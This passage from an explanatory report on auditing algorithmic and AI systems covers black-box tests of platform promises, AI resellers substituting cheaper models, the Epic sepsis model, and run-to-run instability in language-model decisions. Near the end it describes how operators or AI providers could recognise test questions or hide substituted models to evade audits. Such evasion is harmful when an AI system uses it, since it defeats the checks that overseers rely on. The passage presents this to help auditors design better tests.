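A federal court in Texas considered this situation in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company treated the calculations as trade secrets. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them.

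The teachers did not have to prove that any particular score was wrong. Judge Stephen Smith noted that scores could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code, and that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation". He let their claim that this violated due process go to trial, but rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, writing that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact.

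The case settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of such scores as long as the scores could not be verified. The ruling is therefore not a final judgment. It also rests on a constitutional protection for public employees that a private company's staff would not have.

The software in this case calculated each score by comparing teachers across the district, so an auditor would have needed the records of all the teachers and their pupils to recompute even one score. Correcting one teacher's data could also change everyone else's score, and the district told teachers that it would not normally rerun the analysis to fix a single mistake.

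## Testing a system from outside

An auditor who has neither the code nor the decision records can still run a black-box test, in which the auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Suppose the city's website has a page where residents can check whether they would qualify for the housing grant. Anyone can enter an invented household that earned 2,600 a month for ten months and then 900 for two. The leaflet promises this household a grant, so a single "no" is enough to show that the page is using some other rule. However, the city may decide real applications with a different program, which this test doesn't cover.

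Online platforms are harder to test because their recommendations differ from one visit to the next even when the user changes nothing. An auditor who presses a button and then sees fewer unwanted videos can't tell without an experiment whether the button caused the drop.

### From a promise to an experiment

Suppose a video service says that pressing "Not interested" will reduce the number of similar videos it recommends. An auditor could test this in five steps:

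1. Choose a promise with an effect that users can see. A promise to delete viewing data after 30 days would not do, because users see nothing either way.
2. Create matched accounts with the same age, location and viewing history.
3. Pick half of the accounts at random and press the button only on those. Treat all the accounts the same in every other way, and run them at the same time.
4. Count the unwanted recommendations in both groups, preferably without knowing which group each came from.
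5. Test whether chance alone could explain the difference.

The auditor also has to decide beforehand how many recommendations to collect. Suppose 30% of recommendations are unwanted without the button, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 27%. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when the button does nothing, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

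n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73] / (0.30 − 0.27)² ≈ 3,550

The auditor needs about 3,550 recommendations per group. To detect a large effect, such as a fall from 30% to 15%, the auditor would need only about 120 per group.

The formula assumes that the recommendations are independent, but those shown to one account all depend on the same viewing history. The auditor corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of recommendations per account and ρ measures how alike the recommendations within an account are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than recommendations to different accounts, and if ρ is 1, each account's recommendations are either all wanted or all unwanted.

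With 200 recommendations per account and a ρ of just 0.05, the multiplier is 10.95, so the auditor now needs about 38,900 recommendations per group, from 195 accounts. Collecting more from each account hardly helps. Even with a million recommendations per account, the auditor would need about 178 accounts per group.

For the last step, the auditor can use the same shuffling test that Datta and colleagues applied to Google's Ad Settings page, with the labels "pressed" and "not pressed". The auditor must shuffle the labels among whole accounts, not single recommendations. With two accounts in each group, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in six. With five in each group, there are 252 ways, so that chance falls to one in 252.

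### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube says that people can manage their recommendations with its feedback tools. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested this in *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. Five groups saw an added "Stop Recommending" button on videos. In four of these, pressing it sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In the fifth, the button secretly did nothing, as a placebo. The sixth group had no added button.

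Between December 2021 and June 2022, the volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were similar. The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of bad recommendations, according to Mozilla's summary page for the project, *Does this button work?*. "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

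Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found nearly the opposite. In August 2022 they ran 139 simulated users. Each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right, then spent 40 rounds trying to remove that topic with a single strategy. Clicking "Not interested" reduced the topic's share of homepage recommendations by an average of 88%.

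| Signal | Bad recommendations prevented (Ricks and McCrosky) | Fall in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended videos |

Each combination of topic and strategy in the simulated test had only five users, with ten homepage recommendations each, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Liu and colleagues tested six strategies on four topics and two kinds of page, for a total of 48 comparisons. At the 5% level, about two of these would look significant even if no strategy worked. At least 15 were significant, all on the homepage. No strategy significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video.

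The two studies probably got different results because they tested different behaviour. The simulated users repeatedly rejected one topic and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject, often did so only once, and may have kept watching similar videos. The simulated test therefore shows what the button can do, while Mozilla's test better shows what people get from it in ordinary use. Many people get nothing from it because they don't know it exists. Of the American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% had not heard of it.

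Mozilla concluded that YouTube's controls don't really work. Whether YouTube broke a promise is less clear, because it had not said how many similar videos one click would remove. Mozilla acknowledged that a single click perhaps should not suppress a whole topic for good. If YouTube had promised to halve recommendations of similar videos, every control Mozilla tested would have failed.

### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

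YouTube may have changed since both studies were done. A newer test covers TikTok, which relies heavily on how long people watch each video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to match accounts almost exactly. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent while one account watched videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok treated these clones as if they had watched the videos. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

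In the first experiment, two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the videos shown to the first pair, 16% for the second and 4.75% for the third.

Kaplan and colleagues treated the 400 videos shown to each pair as independent. If ρ was 0.05, they carried only as much information as about 37 independent videos. Chance would still be unlikely to explain the fall to 4.75%, but it could explain the fall to 16%. They then ran the experiment fifteen more times with new accounts to compare skipping with the button, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better in ten runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five. Each run has the same statistical problem, but a result that recurs across three topics is more convincing than any single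 run.

They also tested what happened when an account that had skipped 200 videos on a topic started watching such videos again. In 11 of the 15 runs, it soon received significantly more of them than a matching account that kept skipping. This might trouble someone trying to give up gambling, but TikTok could fairly reply that watching a video is a sign of interest.

An AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, labeled videos as on or off topic and missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Such errors make effects harder to detect. In the earlier example, rates of 30% and 27% would appear as roughly 24% and 21%, and the auditor would need about 4,900 recommendations per group instead of 3,550.

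### Facebook's political ads

Some platforms promise to enforce rules on their users. Facebook required advertisers to declare political ads and say who had paid for them, and said it would catch those who didn't. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) tested this without creating any accounts. It examined 33.8 million ads from Facebook's public library and compared Facebook's decisions about undeclared ads with the researchers' own judgement of which ads were political.

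For every 100 ads Facebook flagged, it missed 161 undeclared political ads. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. It was wrong about 83% of the ads that it either flagged or should have flagged. That figure is not an error rate for all ads, because it leaves out the millions of ordinary ads that Facebook rightly ignored, but it is still a poor result for a company that promised to find political ads. The study counted an ad as missed only if it came from a clearly political page, such as a candidate's, so the true number of missed ads was probably higher.

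In July 2025, Meta announced that it would stop carrying political ads on Facebook in the European Union that October. An outsider could test this new promise in much the same way, by searching the library for ads from parties and candidates.

### Paid AI services that supply a different model

Suppose the city's contractor pays a reseller for access to an AI model that reads payslips. If the reseller secretly supplies a cheaper model, the contractor's earlier accuracy tests no longer apply. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such substitutions among unofficial resellers, which are popular in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 resellers whose services had been used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models from each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025.

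The main test compared each reseller's answers with those of known models, using questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers were closest to those of a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for instance, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

To measure the test's error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up services whose real model they knew. The test missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that 3% rate, fewer than one of the 24 services would be wrongly flagged. In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which doesn't suggest that someone was saving money. Such a swap still breaks the reseller's claim, and a researcher who names the advertised model in a paper would be reporting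 results from another one.

A service can also supply the right model but still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Price did not predict how far performance fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the amount of reasoning the model did before answering. An auditor should therefore check both which model a service uses and how well it performs.

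Newer methods aim to make such checks cheaper and harder to evade. *KBF* (2026) describes one that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor first asks the official service a set of candidate questions and keeps those it answers consistently, preferably ones that a cheaper model answers differently. The auditor then asks the reseller the same questions. Because the method uses the official service as the specification, it can't show whether the official provider has changed the model.

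### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It also requires that users be able to choose and change how a platform selects content for them. An auditor might confirm only that a setting for this exists, or might also test whether changing it alters what users see.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked this rule in four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024.

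| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations before and after a change showed that the setting had an influence |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The setting was available and easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | There was not enough evidence that the setting had worked throughout the period |

The auditor's statement about Facebook and Instagram would be true even if the control had no effect. YouTube's auditor examined the effect but did not say how large it was. All three platforms nevertheless received positive conclusions, while TikTok, whose auditor was open about the missing evidence, received a negative one. The reports don't show which platform's controls work best, though a reader comparing only the conclusions might think TikTok's were the worst.

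Auditors differed in the same way when they checked the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling, which applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. Meta's auditor accepted the ages that users had entered. YouTube's auditor said that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential versions may contain stronger tests, and later audits may have improved. They recommend adding experiments with simulated users. One experiment they cite found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A single such label proves that TikTok's explanations can be false, but an auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would have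 missed this.

One proposed test of the ban on profiling minors has a statistical flaw. The auditor gives simulated minors and adults the same interests and counts the ads that match those interests. If minors do not receive significantly fewer, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling them. But with too few accounts, the test would rarely find a significant difference, so a platform that obeyed the law could fail. It would be better to compare simulated minors with different interests. If those who watch gaming videos see many more gaming ads than those who watch beauty videos, that is positive evidence of profiling.

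### What outside tests can miss

Black-box tests reveal little about what causes a system's outputs. Kroll and colleagues point out that a program may treat two similar inputs differently because someone wrote a special exception, because the inputs fall on either side of an ordinary boundary, or because the rule is very sensitive to small changes. The outputs could look the same in all three cases, but the operator would have to fix each one differently.

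Such tests also can't prove that a system has no faults. Suppose the housing-grant program waives the income test for two streets out of 3,000, and an outsider tries households at 100 addresses, each on a different street. The chance of missing both streets is about 93%. Trying every possible input isn't realistic either. If each month's income can be any whole number from 0 to 5,000, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible income histories for one year.

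Results also go out of date, because a platform can change its software the day after a test. By the time Zhang and colleagues published their findings, four of the 17 resellers had closed. The TikTok explanations had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote about them. Auditors should therefore give the dates of their tests.

A dishonest operator may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kroll and colleagues mention that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that AI providers could similarly detect well-known test questions, or could hide the substitution of a cheaper model by using it for only some requests. If a provider used it for one request in ten, the average difference would shrink to a tenth, and an auditor would need about a hundred times as many questions to detect it.

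An auditor's best defence against special treatment by the operator is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that sends everyday questions, each only once, so its requests stand out less. For online platforms, an auditor can collect data from volunteers who already use the platform, as Mozilla did. The operator can't easily treat them differently if it doesn't know who they are.

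### The weakest method, and often the only one available

Kroll and colleagues call black-box evaluation the least powerful way of understanding and verifying a system. Someone who can read the code can run every black-box test and also choose better ones. For example, if they see that the program treats all incomes below 2,000 alike, they need only one test for that range.

Testing from outside is a reasonable way to audit YouTube or TikTok, because the platforms don't show outsiders the code they would need for a stronger method. But many of the decisions that matter most are made with systems that outsiders can't test this way. Urman and colleagues explain that outsiders can rarely test the systems that employers, banks and governments use, because they can't submit inputs and see the results. Several governments use algorithms in visa or deportation decisions, yet Urman and colleagues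 knew of no independent audits of these algorithms.

Outside testing also carries legal risks. In March 2020 a US court ruled that researchers do not commit a crime by creating fictitious accounts to look for discrimination on employment sites, even if the sites' terms forbid it. Companies can still threaten to sue, and few researchers can afford to defend themselves. Urman and colleagues report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, shut down a study of Instagram under pressure from Meta.

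Outside tests are most useful for finding broken promises. Kroll and colleagues are right that passing a black-box test proves little, but a single false explanation on TikTok is enough to refute a promise that explanations will be true, regardless of the code. A regulator can treat a failed test as a reason to demand the code and records. A regulator that already has access to them should still run experiments, because confirming that a setting exists in the code does not show how much it changes what users see.

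Outsiders cannot safely test the program that decides real housing grant applications, because submitting applications for invented households could amount to fraud. The city could solve this by publishing a test version that accepts made-up applications. It would then have to show that the test version is the same as the real program.

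## Systems that learn, change or vary from run to run

An auditor can write the housing-grant rule a second time because it is printed in the leaflet, but nobody writes down the rule of a learned model. Its developers give a program thousands of past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until its answers mostly match. The resulting numbers determine how the model decides new cases.

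Suppose the council amends the ordinance so that a language model decides claims of hardship instead of a caseworker. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This one takes the household's letter and documents as input and outputs "waive" or "do not waive". An auditor can rerun the model on an old file, but that only compares the model with itself. If it got a household's claim wrong in March, it will probably make the same mistake again, and the auditor has no independent version to compare it with.

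The city can still promise things that an auditor can check:

| Promise | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Model 4.1 decides every claim made between March and August | Compare the version in each decision record with the announced one, and rerun a sample of old files |
| A stated accuracy on a stated population | The model agrees with a panel of caseworkers on 95% of this city's claims | Draw a random sample, have the panel decide it without seeing the model's answers, and compare |
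| Stable answers | Two readings of the same file agree at least 99% of the time | Submit each file several times and count the disagreements |

If the model runs on another company's computers, the auditor can't inspect the model file, so they have to rely on the version name the company reports. They can back this up with outside tests that check whether the company has substituted a different model.

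These promises protect a household less than a written rule does. Under a promise of 95% accuracy, the city can decide five in every hundred claims wrongly and still keep the promise, so it should let people appeal to a caseworker.

### Ten ways for AI systems to fail

A system can fail without breaking a promise. Raji and colleagues wanted to describe AI systems that don't work, but found "working" hard to define. One possible definition is being fit for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. Another is meeting the expectations of everyone affected, but that would include nearly all of AI ethics.

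Raji and colleagues classified the 283 failures they had found in an incident database that journalists had helped to compile. All dated from 2012 to 2021 and involved technology that was supposed to be AI or data-driven. The researchers tagged each case with a cause and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. This produced ten categories in four groups, which they illustrated with well-known cases from the press and research. Because the database depends on what people report, the categories show how systems fail but not how often.

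Raji and colleagues did not sort the categories by whether anyone had broken a promise. The last column below does.

| Group | Category | Example | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Detecting criminality from a face | Only if someone claims that it works |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime without accurate records of where crimes occur | Only if someone claims that it works |
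| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that accused innocent people of cheating in English tests | Not of the design, but perhaps of the law or an accuracy claim |
| | Implementation | An Idaho formula for disability support, built from badly corrupted data | Usually, because the system departs from its own plan |
| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident | Only if someone promised the safeguard or the law required it |
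| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness | A search engine that gave people asking about seizures a list of things not to do | If the claim covered those conditions |
| | Adversarial attack | Masks that fool face recognition | Only if someone claimed resistance to attack |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Police searching for suspects with unsuitable photographs | Perhaps by the police, if they ignored instructions |
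| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that accountants did by hand | Yes |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | A product sold for a purpose it can't reliably serve | Yes |

Some design failures cause serious harm without breaking any announced rule. In the English-test case, the software's results led the testing company to call 58% of 58,459 British tests invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If an error rate in that range applied to the tests called invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were wrongly called invalid. An auditor can't report a broken accuracy promise if nobody made one, which is a good reason to require a stated error rate before an agency acts on such results.

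Raji and colleagues classify Amazon's face recognition product as a case of misrepresented capabilities. They report that Amazon had buried its advice about the threshold in manuals that customers didn't read, and that at least one police client said it hadn't known about the advice. This considerably weakens Amazon's objection to the test on members of Congress.

### Checking a claim of 95% accuracy

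Suppose the vendor says the hardship model is 95% accurate. The auditor draws 400 random claims from the city's files, and the model's answer matches the panel's in 364 of them, or 91%. If the true rate were 95%, chance alone would make samples of 400 vary by a typical amount called the standard error:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.0109

(0.95 − 0.91) / 0.0109 ≈ 3.7

The result is 3.7 standard errors below the claim. A model that was 95% accurate would score this low in fewer than one in a thousand samples, so the auditor can rule out bad luck. The model's accuracy on the city's claims is probably between 88% and 93%.

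The vendor may reply that it tested the model on different people. The auditor can check this by dividing the sample into types of claim. Suppose the model has trouble with handwriting:

| Type of letter | Share of vendor's test | Number in city's sample | Right in city's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90% | 280 | 272 (97.1%) |
| Handwritten | 10% | 120 | 92 (76.7%) |

If the city's claims had the same mix as the vendor's test, the accuracy would be 0.90 × 97.1% + 0.10 × 76.7%, or about 95.1%, so the different population explains the whole gap. It also excuses the vendor, provided the city was told what mix of letters the vendor tested. If the brochure gave only the words "95% accurate", or the vendor knew how many of the city's applicants write by hand, the figure was misleading and could lead to legal action. If the city repeated the figure to its residents, it made a false statement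 regardless of what the vendor had disclosed.

The vendor can't use that excuse if the model gets only 91% of typed letters right. The auditor should also choose the types of claim before seeing the results, because a vendor who can try fifty ways of dividing the sample will probably find one that seems to explain the gap.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside check of an accuracy claim concerned a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

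In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Accuracy alone would have hidden this poor performance. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so a program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

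The gap came largely from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't clinically meaningful. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

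So Epic could defend its figure as correct under its own definition. But a hospital buys a warning system to learn about sepsis before its doctors notice it, and the figure was little evidence that the system could do this. A specification for an accuracy claim therefore has to define what counts as a right answer, as well as the population.

Outside tests of the first version elsewhere gave results from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

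In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

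That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many patients. Because the model is trained locally, "version 2" is also a different model at each hospital. An auditor needs a copy of the hospital's trained model and its threshold, because the version number doesn't identify either. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

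Wong and colleagues warn that the new results may make the system look somewhat better than it is. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted those orders. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely. The same problem can arise wherever a system influences the record used to judge it. If caseworkers on the city's panel could see the model's output first, they would probably agree with it more often.

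### Why the same file can get different answers

Epic's first model was a fixed formula, so the same measurements always gave the same score. Language models often give different outputs for the same input. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program calculates a probability for every possible token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A recorded starting value, called a seed, determines the random picks. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

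Even at a temperature of zero, the answers often vary because of rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

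The order changes because providers process many customers' requests together in batches. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics chip repeating the same multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result, so the chip isn't behaving randomly. A passage from this work, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the variation mainly to changes in the provider's workload, which change the batch size. A household's result could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at that moment.

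Usually the difference is far too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. A similar pattern appears in models that report probabilities directly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one such model five times and found that verdicts changed only in cases where the model's average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

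Engineers can largely remove this variation. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software but only one with slower software whose output doesn't depend on batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that keeping more digits in the calculations nearly eliminates the variation.

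A city that rents a model can rarely make such changes. Providers may also send requests to different types of hardware. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected any temperature setting. Fixing the seed doesn't always make results repeatable, since *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that one widely used program can give different results with the same seed when it batches requests.

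### How often decisions change

In an early test of consistency, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) asked three models from 2024 to pick the winner in 500 US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. It asked each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave mixed answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. Judges had disagreed on these cases, so the rates would be lower for routine claims. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, and the answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments.

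Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs but does not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had models judge written answers, lowering the temperature cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated such judgments ten times with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

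A system's overall score can stay nearly the same between runs while individual results change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged test shifted the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. A vendor could honestly report the same accuracy for two runs even if many people would have received different decisions in each.

Two 2026 studies measured how often AI models changed their answers on health tasks when run again. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put 150 questions about breathing problems to three models twice. The two answers disagreed seriously about how urgently the patient needed care in 1.3% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.3% for Grok 4.1. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic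 Home Video* had Gemini 3.1 Pro screen 43 video clips for autism. Between 16% and 37% of the clips, depending on the setup, received different labels in repeated runs. Those figures are rough because there were only 43 clips, but they are far too high for a screening tool that gives each child one run.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested language models on complaints by American bank customers. The models had to choose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again on a later day, it gave the same answer 97.2% of the time.

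Priest also had AI models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older graduate or a younger person who had left education after high school, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint in 3.8% of pairs, and GPT-5-mini did so in 6.3%. Some rewrites altered a fact, but when Priest excluded those that either of two other AI models had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's rate on a subset of complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

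A discrimination audit would have found very little. Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or wealthier people received slightly more generous remedies, but payment rates differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social class, but it didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable.

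The city should therefore say whether it promises the same answer to the same text or to the same facts. The second promise matters more to applicants, who will never send identical letters, but it's harder to test because somebody has to check that each reworded letter states the same facts.

### Thirty-five mixed verdicts

Suppose the auditor has the hardship model read 500 files ten times each. It gives the same verdict every time on 465 files and mixed verdicts on 35, or 7%:

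| Split of the ten verdicts | Files | Chance that two of the ten readings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 7 to 3 | 10 | 47% |
| 5 to 5 | 5 | 56% |

An auditor who compared only two readings would have found about 11 disagreements on average, or 2.3%. Rates from studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared directly. Even with ten readings, an auditor will miss some unstable files. If the model refuses a household 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten readings will be favourable.

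In practice the city reads each file once, so a household whose claim succeeded in seven of the ten readings faces roughly a 30% chance of refusal for reasons unrelated to its circumstances.

The city could run the model on its own computers, remove the effect of batch size and use the same seed for every file. All ten readings would then agree, and an auditor could reproduce any decision exactly. But chance could still decide the result. If the seed happens to lead to a refusal for this household, every rerun will repeat the refusal, including any on appeal, even though most other seeds would have led to a waiver.

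Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody question by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench. A video of the toss would have let anyone confirm how the coin landed without giving the parents a better reason for the result.

Recording the seed is still worthwhile because it lets an auditor reproduce the decision and check for tampering. But an official who chooses the seed can try several until the cousin's claim succeeds, just as the deputy director reran the draw. The city should therefore fix the seed before it sees the applications, or have someone with no stake in the result choose it.

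Taking a majority of several readings reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. If each reading has a 30% chance of refusal, a majority of five will still refuse the household about 16% of the time. Voting does nothing for the evenly split files, and repetition can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. It makes more sense to use the repeated readings to find the doubtful files and send those to a caseworker.

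### Equally accurate models that disagree

The choice of model can be as arbitrary as the choice of random seed. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so training twice on the same data can produce two models that are equally accurate but give some people different answers. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the contractor trains two hardship models, and each gets 364 of the 400 sample claims right. The models agree on every claim if they make the same 36 mistakes, but disagree on 72, or 18% of the sample, if none of their mistakes overlap. Both models are 91% accurate in either case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, explains that this type of arbitrariness concerns whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, not whether the prediction was correct.

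*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, argues that even when many equally good models exist, they may disagree much less than a worst-case calculation suggests. The extent of disagreement depends on how far their predictions overlap. The contractor can measure this by training ten models that differ only in the random seed and counting the households on which they disagree.

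People may also overrule or ignore a model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research has rarely tested whether disagreements between models affect the final decision. Its field experiment in college admissions randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. An auditor could run the same kind of experiment wherever staff make the final decision.

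If the city picks one of the equally accurate models before anyone applies and uses it for every household, it has kept its promise to use a fixed version and has applied one rule to everyone. But a household refused by that model and approved by the other nine could fairly ask why the city chose that one. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which people routinely saw this sort of arbitrariness as unfair. Procedural regularity doesn't answer this objection, which is to the basis of the decision rather than to inconsistency. The city could partly address it by sending households on which the models disagree to a caseworker.

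### Updates and systems that keep learning

A provider can change a model without telling its customers. Many services offer a model name, such as "latest", that always points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used such a name and didn't log which version answered in its main runs. A separate check of 2,250 requests on the same day found only one version. If the city had saved the version with each decision, its auditor wouldn't need to infer it.

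In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 2,377 student essays. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer one was significantly stricter or more lenient, by as much as 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that switched to a stricter model could mistake the lower scores for a decline in its students' writing. One provider also withdrew a model partway through the study. If a provider withdraws a model that has decided real cases, nobody outside the provider can rerun them.

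Sunkavalli found that re-marking the same 20 essays after each change would have caught four of the five shifts, while catching the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The city could keep a frozen test set of hardship files that a panel has already decided. The vendor must not see these files or train on them, since the model could then learn the answers. The city should run the set after every announced change, and about once a month to catch unannounced ones.

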